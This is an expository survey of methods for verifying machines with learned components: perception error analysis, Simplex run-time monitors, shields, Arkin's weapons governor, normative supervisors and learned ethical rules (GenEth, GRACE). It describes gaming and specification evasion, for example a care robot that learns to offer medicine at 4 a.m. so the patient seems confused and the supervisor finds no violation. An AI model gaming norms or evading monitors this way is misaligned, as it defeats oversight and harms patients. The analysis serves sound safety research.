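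Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (2020), searched a flight simulator for conditions that made the system fail, and found some in which the aircraft left the runway. They identified several causes, retrained the network and removed some of the failures. Each failure they found definitely occurs, at least in the simulator, but this kind of search can't show that no others remain.

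Sydney Katz and colleagues produced a proof instead, in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). They used a second network to generate the camera's pictures and verified the two networks together, as with the road scenes in the verification competition. For the starting positions that pass, the proof guarantees that the aircraft stays within safe limits whichever pictures the second network generates. It doesn't cover anything missing from the training photographs, such as snow.

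*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), by Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues, replaces the camera and the network with a table of error rates. For each true position of the aircraft, the table gives the probability of each estimate, as measured on labelled pictures. The model checker PRISM can then calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway, with a margin for the limited number of pictures. This result is more useful to a regulator than the network's accuracy alone because it describes the whole system.

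The calculation assumes that the pictures are representative and that errors in successive pictures are independent given the aircraft's true position. The second assumption is risky. Suppose the estimate is badly wrong in 1% of pictures and the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after ten bad estimates in a row. If errors are independent, the chance that any given ten pictures are all bad is 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible. But if a long shadow spoils every picture for several seconds, ten bad estimates in a row will happen about as often as such shadows do. The two sensors raised the same problem, which here affects successive pictures from one camera.

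Păsăreanu and colleagues also worked backwards from the safety requirement, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). They left the network out of the analysis and had a program calculate the weakest assumption about its outputs that would keep the aircraft safe. The guarantee holds for any network that satisfies this assumption, however it works inside. The method avoids guesses about error rates, and developers can use the assumption as a target for training and testing or as the basis for a run-time monitor. The analysis doesn't show that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption.

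### Designing the decisions around the errors

All of these studies take the controller as given and examine how much error it can tolerate. In *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2022), Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues instead choose the controller to suit the errors, using a method called DeepDECS. During operation, quick checks on the network sort its answers into more and less trustworthy groups. One check tests whether a slightly altered input would get the same answer. The researchers measure each group's error rates on test data and put them into a probabilistic model of the whole system. A program then searches for controllers that meet the requirements and make the best trade-offs between, say, safety and speed. They tried the method on a mobile robot that must avoid collisions and on a system that keeps drivers attentive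 in a partly automated car.

Suppose the car that misses one person in 10,000 had such a check. In 1% of encounters the answer fails the check, and there the miss rate is 8 in 1,000. In the other 99% it is 2 in 100,000. The car slows down whenever an answer fails the check, so that only one miss in 20 then leads to a collision instead of one in two. The collision rate becomes:

0.01 × 0.008 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.00002 × 0.5 ≈ 1.4 in 100,000

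This is 72% lower than before, with the same network and very little time lost. It is still about 140 times the target, and most of the remainder comes from misses that passed the check. DeepDECS proves that the controller meets its requirements in the model. That guarantee extends to the road only if the measured error rates still apply there.

A statistical method called conformal prediction needs fewer assumptions about the network. Engineers measure its error in 9,999 encounters and take the largest as their margin. If the next encounter comes from the same source as the others, the probability that its error exceeds the margin is at most one in 10,000. The decision-maker can then treat every pedestrian as closer by that margin. But that probability is an average across encounters, so the errors that exceed the margin might all happen at night. A single huge error among the 9,999 may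 also make the margin so wide that the car hardly moves.

### Facts that nobody can measure

All these methods compare the network's output with the truth. For a taxiing aircraft, the truth is a distance that anyone can measure with a tape. The care robot's engineers can also count its errors about whether a patient swallowed her tablet. They could then write a contract that perception misses at most one refusal in 1,000, prove that the robot acts properly on every refusal it recognises, and tell the hospital how often the whole system might mishandle a refusal.

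Other facts that an ethical rule needs are harder to check. The robot may have to treat a refusal differently if the patient is confused, frightened or under pressure from a relative. Nurses can disagree about whether a patient is in one of these states, as they do about verdicts, so a measured error rate again depends on who labelled the films. Drechsler and Plump's program has the same problem when it relies on another component to recognise manipulation. A hospital can reduce the problem by writing rules that use facts that are easier to check, such as whether the patient can repeat back what the drug is for. It would then have to decide whether a rule about repeating words still protects the intended patients.

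## Can a verified monitor keep a learned component within ethical limits?

If a network also chooses the actions, engineers no longer have a decision-making component they can read and check. They can instead verify a run-time monitor, a simpler program that permits, blocks or replaces each action the network proposes. Control engineers designed such monitors for physical safety, and machine ethics researchers have adapted the idea to moral and legal rules.

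### The Simplex architecture

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the three parts of Simplex, an architecture that dates from the 1990s. An advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. A baseline controller is simple and certified in advance. A decision module, also certified in advance, determines which controller is in charge. The baseline controller needs only a simple, verified way to maintain or recover safety, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), so it doesn't have to be able to do the whole job.

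*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a single manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards, and doesn't need to be able to fly a mission.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no limit, from recoverable states, in which the baseline controller can take over and keep the machine within its limits from then on. A car driving at 100 kilometres an hour towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything yet, but the state isn't recoverable because the car can't stop in time. The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while the state is still recoverable.

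Suppose the care robot travels at up to 1 metre per second and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 1 metre. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the robot can cover another 10 centimetres before the next check. It must therefore brake as soon as an obstacle is less than 1.1 metres away, whatever the network proposes.

In the traditional design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently after a switch. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a way to return control to the network and retrained it after it proposed an unsafe action. They tried this on a rover crossing an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas.

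*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't require verifying the baseline controller in advance. A program checks a backup plan before it lets the network's next command through. If the plan fails the check, the machine follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

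### Why a monitor must look ahead

A small hospital ward is enough to show what goes wrong when a monitor checks only the next step:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| store | corridor | ramp | fire exit |
| nurses' station | day room | bed A | bed B |

At each step, the robot waits or moves to a square above, below or beside its own. The fire exit leads to the next ward but is locked at night. There are three rules:

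- Never enter a square with a bed in it.
- Never wait on the ramp or at the fire exit.
- Never travel from right to left on the ramp or from the fire exit.

One night the network proposes going from the corridor to the ramp, which it has learned is the quickest way to the next ward. A monitor that checks single steps allows this, because entering the ramp breaks no rule. It also allows the next step, to the fire exit. There the robot can only wait, go back or turn into bed B, and each of these breaks a rule.

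Looking one step further ahead isn't enough. The monitor would then block the robot from entering the fire exit, but the robot would already be on the ramp, where it is not allowed to wait, reverse or enter bed A. With a longer ramp, the monitor would have to look even further ahead.

Engineers can avoid choosing a distance by working backwards. They start with the six squares that have no bed and remove any square from which no permitted move, including waiting, ends in a remaining square. This removes the fire exit. Repeating the step removes the ramp, because its only permitted move leads to the fire exit. A third pass removes nothing. The robot can stay in the four remaining squares indefinitely without breaking a rule. To keep it there, the monitor has to block only one move besides those the rules forbid, the move from the corridor to the ramp.

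### Shielding a machine that learns by trial and error

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) uses this kind of calculation to restrict reinforcement learners. The designers supply a specification and a simplified model of the environment, and a program treats the problem as a game in which the environment may do anything the model allows. A state counts as safe only if the controller has a strategy that stays safe whatever the environment does, as *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) explains. The resulting monitor, called a shield, either gives the learner a list of safe actions or corrects its choice afterwards.

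*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) points out that a shield protects the system both during and after learning. This helps with a problem in the QSOM electricity experiment, where programs kept trying random actions. A shielded care robot could still experiment, but only with actions the shield allows.

The guarantee depends on the model, and the 2017 method makes this explicit. If the surroundings do something the model rules out, the algorithm counts the game as won, because a shield only has to work where the model is correct. One of the paper's games has 602 states, including a single "paradise state" that represents all such situations. If the model of a real ward treats the fire exit as always open, but the exit is closed at night, the shield lets the robot onto the ramp and the robot gets stuck, even though the proof is correct.

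*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this dependence by allowing for uncertainty about the model's probabilities. It requires the system to stay safe with at least a chosen probability, even in the worst case within that uncertainty. This helps if engineers are unsure how often the exit is locked, but not if they left the lock out of the model.

### Arkin's governor for weapons

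Ronald Arkin and his colleagues designed the best-known monitor for ethical rules. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a "bolt-on component" between a military robot's control system and its weapons, named after the device that regulated James Watt's steam engine. It converts sensor data and intelligence reports into statements such as "the target is near a medical facility". It permits an attack only if all of these hold:

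- The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
- No prohibition from the laws of war or the rules of engagement applies.
- At least one rule of engagement requires the attack.
- Some choice of weapon and aim keeps harm to civilians proportionate to the military need.

Otherwise the robot doesn't fire, and the governor informs the operator of the possible violation.

In one of the team's simulations, a drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the attack. It had correctly applied its table of acceptable harm, which the researchers had filled with hypothetical values. Checking whether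 the table was right is a matter of validation.

This approach suits weapons for two reasons. The robot can always fall back on holding its fire. And the laws of war state fairly clearly what they forbid, so Arkin and colleagues could use a simple logic. They say healthcare would need a richer one. But they also concede that the accurate target recognition they assume is beyond current technology in most situations.

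They added an "ethical adaptor", which changes the robot's behaviour after something goes wrong. Arkin explains in *Moral Emotions for Robots* that it uses a mathematical model of guilt. When an attack causes unexpectedly high damage, the adaptor alters the robot's behaviour to make a repeat less likely. This suggests that it tightens restrictions, but Arkin doesn't say whether it can ever relax them.

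If the adaptor can only shrink the set of permitted attacks, a proof that the governor never permits a forbidden attack remains valid after every adjustment. If it can also enlarge the set, someone must verify the adjustments too. In either case, soldiers are allowed to loosen the limits by overriding the governor. Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that military lawyers would then receive a message for review, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks.

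Even a monitor that only tightens its limits can cause problems outside warfare. If an adjustment banned the care robot from waiting in the corridor, the robot could have no permitted move when people were standing in the neighbouring squares. Engineers would have to recalculate the safe squares after each change.

### Predicting consequences

Alan Winfield's consequence engine, which controlled the robot that intercepted people walking towards a hole, simulates each available action and relies less on lists of forbidden ones. It scores the predicted result for everyone involved: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If all the actions are equally safe for the human, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least harmful to the human, which may mean deliberately colliding with someone to prevent a fall.

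The physical robot, which often failed with two "humans" in danger, succeeded every time with one.

Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine to make it verifiable. They gave it four actions and used a model checker to assign every combination of four possible outcomes to each action, for a total of 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. They proved that the engine never selects an action that it predicts will let the human fall unless it predicts a fall for every other action too.

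Dennis and colleagues also ran the engine in a model of a five-by-five grid with two people. One never fell into the hole, but the other fell with a probability of about 72%. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the nearest safe square to its goal, because nobody was in danger yet. By the time the second person was in danger, the hole lay between that person and the robot. Every choice was correct by the engine's own standard, but the engine simulated only one action at a time. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect when an action will lead to a situation where only unethical actions are left.

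### Normative supervisors and restraining bolts

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a more flexible filter in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). A logic program checks every available action against written norms, which may have exceptions, and removes those that break one. If none complies, it selects the least serious violation. They tested it on Pac-Man, including the "vegan" version. Because the supervisor checks only the current move, Pac-Man can still turn into a passage and end up between two ghosts it is forbidden to eat.

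Neufeld's later design moves the norms into training. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a program checks whether the agent has just violated a norm and sends the result to the learner, which prioritizes compliance over its task. The agent can then learn that a move leads to a violation many steps later. But because compliance is now learned, the proof about the filter no longer applies to the machine's behavior.

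Restraining bolts, introduced by De Giacomo and colleagues (2019), involve a similar trade-off. A bolt has its own sensors, separate from the learner's, and a specification in temporal logic, which can express requirements about the order of events. It gives the learner extra reward for behaviour that satisfies the specification. In one experiment, a robot serving drinks at a party had to learn not to give alcohol to minors. The bolt doesn't physically prevent violations. If satisfying the specification earns 10 points and violating it saves enough time to earn 12, the learner earns more by violating it. Designers can choose larger rewards, but they still have to check whether the machine has learned to comply.

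Alcaraz identifies another risk, which he calls norm avoidance: an agent can learn to game a norm, for example by creating circumstances in which it no longer applies. Suppose a hospital forbids a care robot to repeat an offer of medicine after a refusal unless the patient was confused, and the robot earns a reward for each dose taken. The robot might learn to make its first offer at four in the morning, when a newly woken patient would seem confused. A supervisor that checks each offer against the rule would find no violation. The hospital could add a rule about waking patients, but only after someone noticed what the robot was doing.

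### A governor that has learned what counts as harm

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, present a monitor for robot arms. It reads a written description of a task, calculates an ethical risk score, and moves the arm to a safe position if the score reaches a threshold. The score is:

R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − m) + 0.2V

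Here p is the estimated probability that the task is unethical, m is the larger of the two probabilities (ethical and unethical), and V is their variance. The formula and the threshold are easy to check, but the probabilities come from DistilBERT, a small language model trained on everyday descriptions that people labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

So the risk estimate is learned, and the other terms in the formula don't compensate for that. With only two possible labels, p determines both m and V, and R rises whenever p does. Comparing R with a threshold is therefore equivalent to comparing p with some other threshold, so the monitor's decision depends entirely on p, which comes from a neural network that learned its ethics bottom-up.

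That network correctly classified only about 73% of the 2,782 descriptions held back from training. It missed 33% of the unacceptable ones (419 of 1,285) and wrongly flagged 22% of the acceptable ones (324 of 1,497). During training, its loss, a measure of error, rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on the held-back descriptions but fell on the training examples, which usually means that a network is memorising its examples. Its creators say that it needs to generalise more reliably before large-scale use.

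The robot-arm tests were also simulations based on written task descriptions, which can omit facts that affect whether a task is harmful. For example, the instruction "Bring her the tablets" would be worded the same whether or not the patient had already taken today's dose.

A learned monitor may still reduce harm if its mistakes differ from those of the component it supervises. One that catches two-thirds of the bad proposals is better than none. But its makers would need tests to support that claim, because a proof about the threshold doesn't show that the number being compared with it is accurate.

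### When does a monitor give a real guarantee?

A monitor can guarantee that a machine keeps to a norm only under certain conditions:

- The monitor receives correct facts.
- Its model covers everything that can happen.
- Every state it allows has a safe fallback that the machine can reach in time.
- The norm can be stated as a limit on the machine's actions.

Perception errors undermine a monitor in the same way they undermine a proof about decisions. Giving the monitor its own sensors, as in a restraining bolt, helps because a monitor that shares the network's camera will often miss the same patient the network misses.

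A wheeled robot can usually stop, but stopping isn't always a safe fallback. Suppose the care robot is helping a patient out of bed and the monitor detects a fault when she is halfway up. Letting go could make her fall, and holding still could hurt her. The monitor would have to prevent the lift from starting unless, at every point, the robot could either finish it or lower her again using only verified movements.

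Some norms require an action instead of forbidding one. A monitor can enforce "call a nurse within ten minutes of an insulin refusal", because it can place the call itself when the time is nearly up. It can't detect a violation of "call a nurse eventually", because the robot might still call, however long it has waited. Designers have to add a deadline, which means deciding how long a delay is acceptable.

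### Force and dignity

"Never press on the patient with more than 50 newtons" meets these conditions fairly well. A sensor can measure the force, and engineers can convert the norm into a limit on the robot's speed. If an arm of mass m moving at speed v touches a body that resists like a spring of stiffness k, the peak force is about v√(km), ignoring any further push from the motors. For a 4-kilogram arm and a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, that is 200v. The monitor therefore has to keep the arm below 0.25 metres per second whenever it might touch the patient. Engineers can dispute the stiffness, but it is a well-defined quantity that they can measure.

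The rule "Respect the patient's dignity" gives the monitor nothing comparable to calculate, because the same action can be respectful or humiliating depending on the situation. Opening the curtain on a sunny morning is kind, unless the patient is undressed. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, note that dignity means different things in different cultures, and that duties written as constraints or shields are brittle when a situation is ambiguous or new. Their own proposal still puts a hard filter for non-negotiable rules in front of its more flexible components.

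A hospital can express part of dignity as rules for a robot: it must knock, never discuss medicines in front of visitors, and never film in the bathroom. A monitor could enforce all of these rules, but the robot could obey them and still talk to an old woman as if she were a child. The hospital would have a guarantee that the robot follows the rules, but not that it respects patients' dignity in other ways.

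Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, agree that fairness, privacy and social acceptability are hard to specify as strict logical limits. They propose a filter that grades violations and makes small corrections, and that can take account of a whole course of behaviour instead of single actions. For a single action, the filter chooses the u that minimises:

(u − u₀)² + η × (size of the violation)

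Here u₀ is the action the network proposed and η sets the weight given to violations. Suppose the network proposes pressing with 80 newtons and the limit is 50. With η = 20, the filter outputs 70 newtons, which is gentler but still over the limit. The output falls to 50 only if η is at least 60. A graded filter can therefore reduce violations without preventing them. Someone also still has to define how to measure each violation numerically, including violations of dignity.

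Dennis and colleagues also note that a home robot's duty to report can conflict with privacy. Their engine rates an outcome as equally bad in every context. A monitor can apply a written priority between privacy and reporting, but it can't establish that the priority is right for a particular patient.

### The cost of blocking useful actions

A useful monitor has to let most good actions through. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design with a fallback controller that may perform worse in exchange for safety. The design returns control to the better-performing controller once the system is safe and stable.

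Caution about other people's behaviour is often the most expensive part. The care robot needed 1.1 metres to stop for a fixed obstacle. If a patient might walk towards it at 1 metre per second during the two seconds it takes to brake, it needs about 3.2 metres, which few wards have to spare. At 0.3 metres per second, the robot would need only about 0.8 metres, but its rounds would take more than three times as long. (She could still walk into it after it had stopped, so the most the monitor can promise is that the robot won't be moving when they touch.)

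Better calculation can prevent a shield from blocking some useful actions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes shields based on the most permissive winning strategy, which block an action only if it would take the system out of the set of safe states. On the small ward, this meant blocking one move. But no calculation within the model can recover useful actions that the model wrongly classifies as dangerous.

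A learned monitor could raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 proposed tasks are unethical and the robot-arm governor makes errors at the rates measured in its tests. It would stop about seven of the 10 unethical tasks and about 214 of the 990 acceptable ones. About 97% of its interventions would be mistakes, and staff who saw this would soon be tempted to switch it off.

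A monitor can also block the morally right action. A rule that keeps the robot out of the bathroom protects a patient's privacy, but it also stops the robot from finding her if she has fallen. Designers can make an exception for falls, but the monitor then needs a reliable way to detect a fall behind a closed door, and a robot rewarded for finding patients quickly may learn to set off the detector.

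## Can learned ethics be turned into rules that can be checked?

A monitor limits what a network does without revealing what the network has learned. Some designers instead have the machine convert what it learns into explicit rules, which it then uses to make decisions.

Many of these systems use inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules instead of weights. The program receives examples that the rule should accept and others that it should reject, and searches for a rule that sorts them all correctly. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) recommends the method because people can easily understand its output. It can also work with very few examples. In MedEthEx, an early medical system, Anderson, Anderson and Armen used a type of dilemma with 18 possible combinations of three duties, and four training cases produced a rule that covered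 the other 14. (With so few combinations, a hospital could also just ask its ethicists about all 18.)

### From verdicts to a rule in GenEth

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that does this for any kind of dilemma. An ethicist scores two actions on how far each satisfies or violates the relevant duties, and says which action is better. The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's.

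Their main example is a car that must decide whether to take control from its driver. Suppose the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no reason. Taking control scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy. Leaving the driver alone scores −1 and 1. The ethicist prefers taking control, so the differences are +2 for the lane and −2 for autonomy. Anderson and Anderson give six such cases:

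| Situation | Better action | Avoiding collision | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of lane | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
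| 4. Hay bale ahead, another vehicle close behind | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| 5. Driver speeds for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6. Person ahead, driver isn't braking | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

GenEth has to learn when an action X is at least as good as an action Y. It starts with a rule that accepts every comparison, so all actions count as equally good. Swapping the two actions in case 1 gives a comparison that the rule should reject, with a difference of −2 for autonomy. GenEth raises the minimum difference that the rule accepts until it rejects the swapped case:

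- autonomy ≥ −1

Case 2 doesn't fit, because the better action there has −2 for autonomy. GenEth tightens the first clause and adds a second:

- lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1, or
- lane ≥ 1

Case 3 already fits this rule. After case 4, the rule has three clauses:

- lane ≥ 1, or
- collision ≥ 1, or
- lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3

This rule matches the ethicist's judgments on all four cases, but in case 6 a car using it would let the driver run the person over. Leaving the driver alone is 2 points better for autonomy and 2 points worse for preventing harm. That comparison satisfies the last clause, while the opposite comparison satisfies none.

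Cases 5 and 6 correct the mistake. With all six cases, GenEth concludes that X is at least as good as Y if any of these is true:

- X is better at staying in lane.
- X is better at avoiding a collision.
- X is better at preventing harm.
- X is better at keeping to the speed limit, and at most one point worse at preventing harm.
- X is at most one point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm.

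### Checking the finished rule

The rule is short enough to check for mistakes by hand. Suppose a car can stay in lane and hit a cyclist hard (1 for staying in lane, −2 for preventing harm), swerve out of the lane to protect her (−1 and 2), or brake in lane and knock her gently (1 and 0). The other scores are equal. The rule ranks hitting her hard at least as high as swerving because the car stays in its lane, and swerving at least as high as hitting her hard because it prevents harm. It therefore ranks the two equally.

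Ties can lead the car to choose a worse action over a better one. The rule ties swerving with both braking and hitting the cyclist hard, yet it ranks braking strictly above hitting her hard. Anderson and Anderson propose sorting the available actions with the rule and taking the best. This works only if the comparisons are transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The comparisons here are not transitive. A simple sorting program that compares neighbours would leave the list "hit, swerve, brake" unchanged, and the car would take the first action and hit the cyclist.

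Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything an assisted-driving system should do, and expect more cases to refine the rule. An ethicist could add the verdict that swerving is better than hitting her. But GenEth searches for the most general rule that fits, so it might tighten the first clause only enough to exclude a harm difference of −4 and still accept −3.

A program could find this fault by testing every ordered triple of actions for transitivity. The scores allow 1,125 actions, which make about 1.4 billion triples, few enough for this to be practical. The same search would work on a neural network that received the same five scores. With the rule, people can also see which clause causes the fault, and GenEth links each clause to the cases behind it.

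### How often did ethicists agree?

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules for driving, search and rescue, medication reminders and decisions about whether to reconsider treatment. They used a version of the ethical Turing test in which five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's, and there was no question on which a majority of the ethicists disagreed with the program.

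This is weak evidence about new cases, because 60% of the questions were training cases. One of the five ethicists had also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The four outside ethicists agreed with the program in 95 of their 112 answers (85%). Only about 44 of the 140 total answers came from outside ethicists on new questions.

The ethicists disagreed with the program most about treatment, specifically whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind or accept her decision as final. The care robot faces a very similar problem. Anderson and Anderson think a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive area. But Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later applied the same approach to eldercare, with a simulated robot and a real one.

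### People choose the cases and the scores

A model checker can't verify that the scores make sense. In case 4, where another vehicle may run into the driver's car, the two actions score 2 and −2 for preventing harm. In case 6, where the car is about to hit a person, the actions score only 1 and −1 for preventing harm, and both score 0 for avoiding a collision. Someone chose these numbers, and different ones would give a different rule. Charisi and colleagues similarly argue that designers who choose features based on consequences instead of motives have already partly chosen a moral theory.

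GenEth helps ethicists notice missing features. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, it requires a new feature or a finer scale to tell them apart. This can expose the reason for a disagreement, but it can also tempt an ethicist to invent a difference to justify a wrong verdict.

Anderson and Anderson say machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree, so they train GenEth on cases with a consensus. But the finished rule compares any two actions it is given, including ones that would divide ethicists. Six cases are also far too few for a statistical guarantee. By the formula Shaw and colleagues use, a rule with up to five such clauses would need about 5,200 representative cases for 95% confidence that it is wrong at most 1% of the time.

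Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object to learning principles from verdicts at all. They cite research in which professional ethicists' judgements were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's. They also argue that what people think is right can't by itself establish what is right. In their own hybrid, people justify the principles independently and express them in logic. Each principle yields a factual claim that must be true for an action to be ethical, and machine learning may be used only to help judge whether that claim is true. This avoids copying the ethicists' biases, but the guarantee is again conditional on learned facts.

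GenEth's rule also needs correct facts, because the car must work out the scores while it is moving. In case 3, the car's evidence for an emergency is that the driver has set the satnav for a hospital. A hospital porter late for work would set the same destination. If the car scored his journey as a chance to save a life, it would be applying the rule correctly when it let him speed.

### GRACE and the human adviser

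GRACE, a design described in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026), can keep learning rules while the machine is in use. It divides the machine into three modules. The moral module uses written rules to work out which types of action are permissible. The decision-making module, which can be an opaque language model, chooses an action that serves its task. The guard, a run-time monitor, blocks the action if it doesn't belong to a permissible type. An adviser, such as a supervisor or a committee of experts, can object to the machine's action, stating what it should have done and why. The moral module turns that reason into a new rule.

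The main example is an imaginary chatbot therapist. It starts with a rule to protect private information and a higher-priority rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. An effective call for help would reveal his location, which is private, so the chatbot does nothing. The adviser objects that the chatbot should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds a rule to report such risks and gives it priority over privacy.

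The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. The rule to report the risk now conflicts with the rule to follow his wishes. Nobody has ranked the two, so the moral module permits either action and leaves the choice to the decision-making module. Jahn and colleagues see this as an advantage because that module can estimate how real the danger is. But the patient's request has moved a decision about his life from the written rules to a module that nobody can read. The guard would stop a call to a non-emergency number, but it would accept a decision not to call.

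Explicit rules do let engineers find this gap in advance. If they used a model checker to test whether the rules ever permit the chatbot to leave a foreseeable self-harm risk unreported, it would reveal this conflict, and people could decide which rule takes priority before a patient was in danger.

The adviser's correction may also be too broad. The new rule applies to any foreseeable harm, so a patient who mentioned that she was going running on a sprained ankle might have her plans and location reported. The adviser could correct that too, but perhaps only after the report had been made.

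Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They have not yet tested how well the full design follows its rules or learns from real advisers.

### Formal Raising and ranked properties

In Formal Raising, people write the ethical rules first and then use them in a machine's development. Drechsler and Plump represent each rule as a property that an action either violates or doesn't. In their illustrative list, protecting life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The program compares two actions at the highest priority where they differ. If an attacker asks where somebody is, telling the truth would endanger a life and lying would violate only truthfulness, so the program chooses the lie without anyone having to write an exception for lying to attackers.

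If two actions violate exactly the same properties, the program reports that it can't choose between them. This is safer than an arbitrary choice. Developers can take such cases to a human teacher, and can also turn the program's verdicts into training examples for a language model. Drechsler and Plump say that verifying the internals of an arbitrary language model is unrealistic with current techniques, so the guarantee comes from using the written properties to select actions.

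As with GenEth, we can find odd consequences by reading the program. It classifies an action only as endangering human life or not, so endangering ten people counts the same as endangering one. If the action that endangers one person also reveals private information, the program selects the action that endangers ten. Non-discrimination is a "hard" rule in the example and protecting life isn't, so the program would select an action that lets someone die over one that discriminates. Drechsler and Plump don't present their ranking as correct for everyone, and they suggest that later versions could account for degrees of risk.

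They also say that the proof depends on a correct description of the situation. For the care robot, most of the moral difficulty could lie in that description. If missing one dose of insulin counts as endangering life, the robot must override the patient's wishes, because life outranks autonomy. If it counts as neither a danger to life nor a serious harm, the robot must respect those wishes. Somebody has to decide how large a risk counts as "endangering", and a network may have to estimate the risk.

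Drechsler and Plump suggest that a language model could draft properties from written policies. Other programs would check the drafts for contradictions and redundancy, and human experts would approve them. Programs can easily detect contradictions, but the experts would have to notice if a draft left out half of a policy.

### Does every new rule need fresh verification?

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes an agent that learns rules from a trainer's verdicts and adds them to its knowledge base. Its ethical rules are defaults, which apply unless there is an exception. A new rule can change what an old one permits, so a property that engineers have already proved may no longer hold. In GRACE, a single correction made it permissible to reveal a patient's location.

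As with the weapons governor, a new rule that only forbids actions can't invalidate a proof that the robot never takes a particular action, but it can invalidate a proof that the robot always calls a nurse, because the rule might forbid the call. So engineers should recheck the whole set of rules after every change, unless they can show that the change doesn't affect what they proved.

Checking a small set of learned rules takes little computation. The driving example allows 18,225 combinations of differences, so a program could compare the old and new rules on every one and list the verdicts that changed. Engineers could also write down some general principles in advance and reject any learned rule that violates them. Charisi and colleagues point out that this is possible because the learned parts of a symbolic system have a clear function. Dennis and Fisher's proposal to recheck a machine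 against standard scenarios whenever its values change could also be used here.

People have to decide whether the changed verdicts are right, which takes longer. If an adviser corrects the care robot at midnight, the hospital has to choose between a new rule that nobody has reviewed and an old one with a known fault. Until the ethics committee has met, the hospital could have the robot call a nurse whenever the two rules disagree.

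### Do extracted rules describe a network faithfully?

GenEth's rule makes the decisions itself. Other methods first train an unreadable model, then extract rules that imitate it. Anderson and Anderson warn that when the model is a support vector machine, a type of learned classifier, the extracted rules may overlap or leave some cases uncovered, or the method may need to set aside training cases, which are scarce in ethics.

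How much this matters depends on whether the network stays in use. If the hospital discards the network and installs the rules, a model checker can verify the rules directly. The rules may match the nurses' verdicts less well than the network did, but the hospital can measure the difference.

If the network keeps making the decisions, a proof about the rules may not hold for the network wherever the two disagree. Suppose the rules match the care robot's network on 98% of its 1,024 possible inputs, so they differ on about 20. Engineers might prove that following the rules means reporting every refusal of insulin, but the network might still fail to report a refusal in any of those 20 cases.

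Extracted rules can also make a network look better than it is. The rule "report if the harm is serious" would match almost all the training answers of the network that had learned to react to heart drugs instead of danger. An inspector would approve the rule, but the network would still fail to report a dangerous refusal of insulin.

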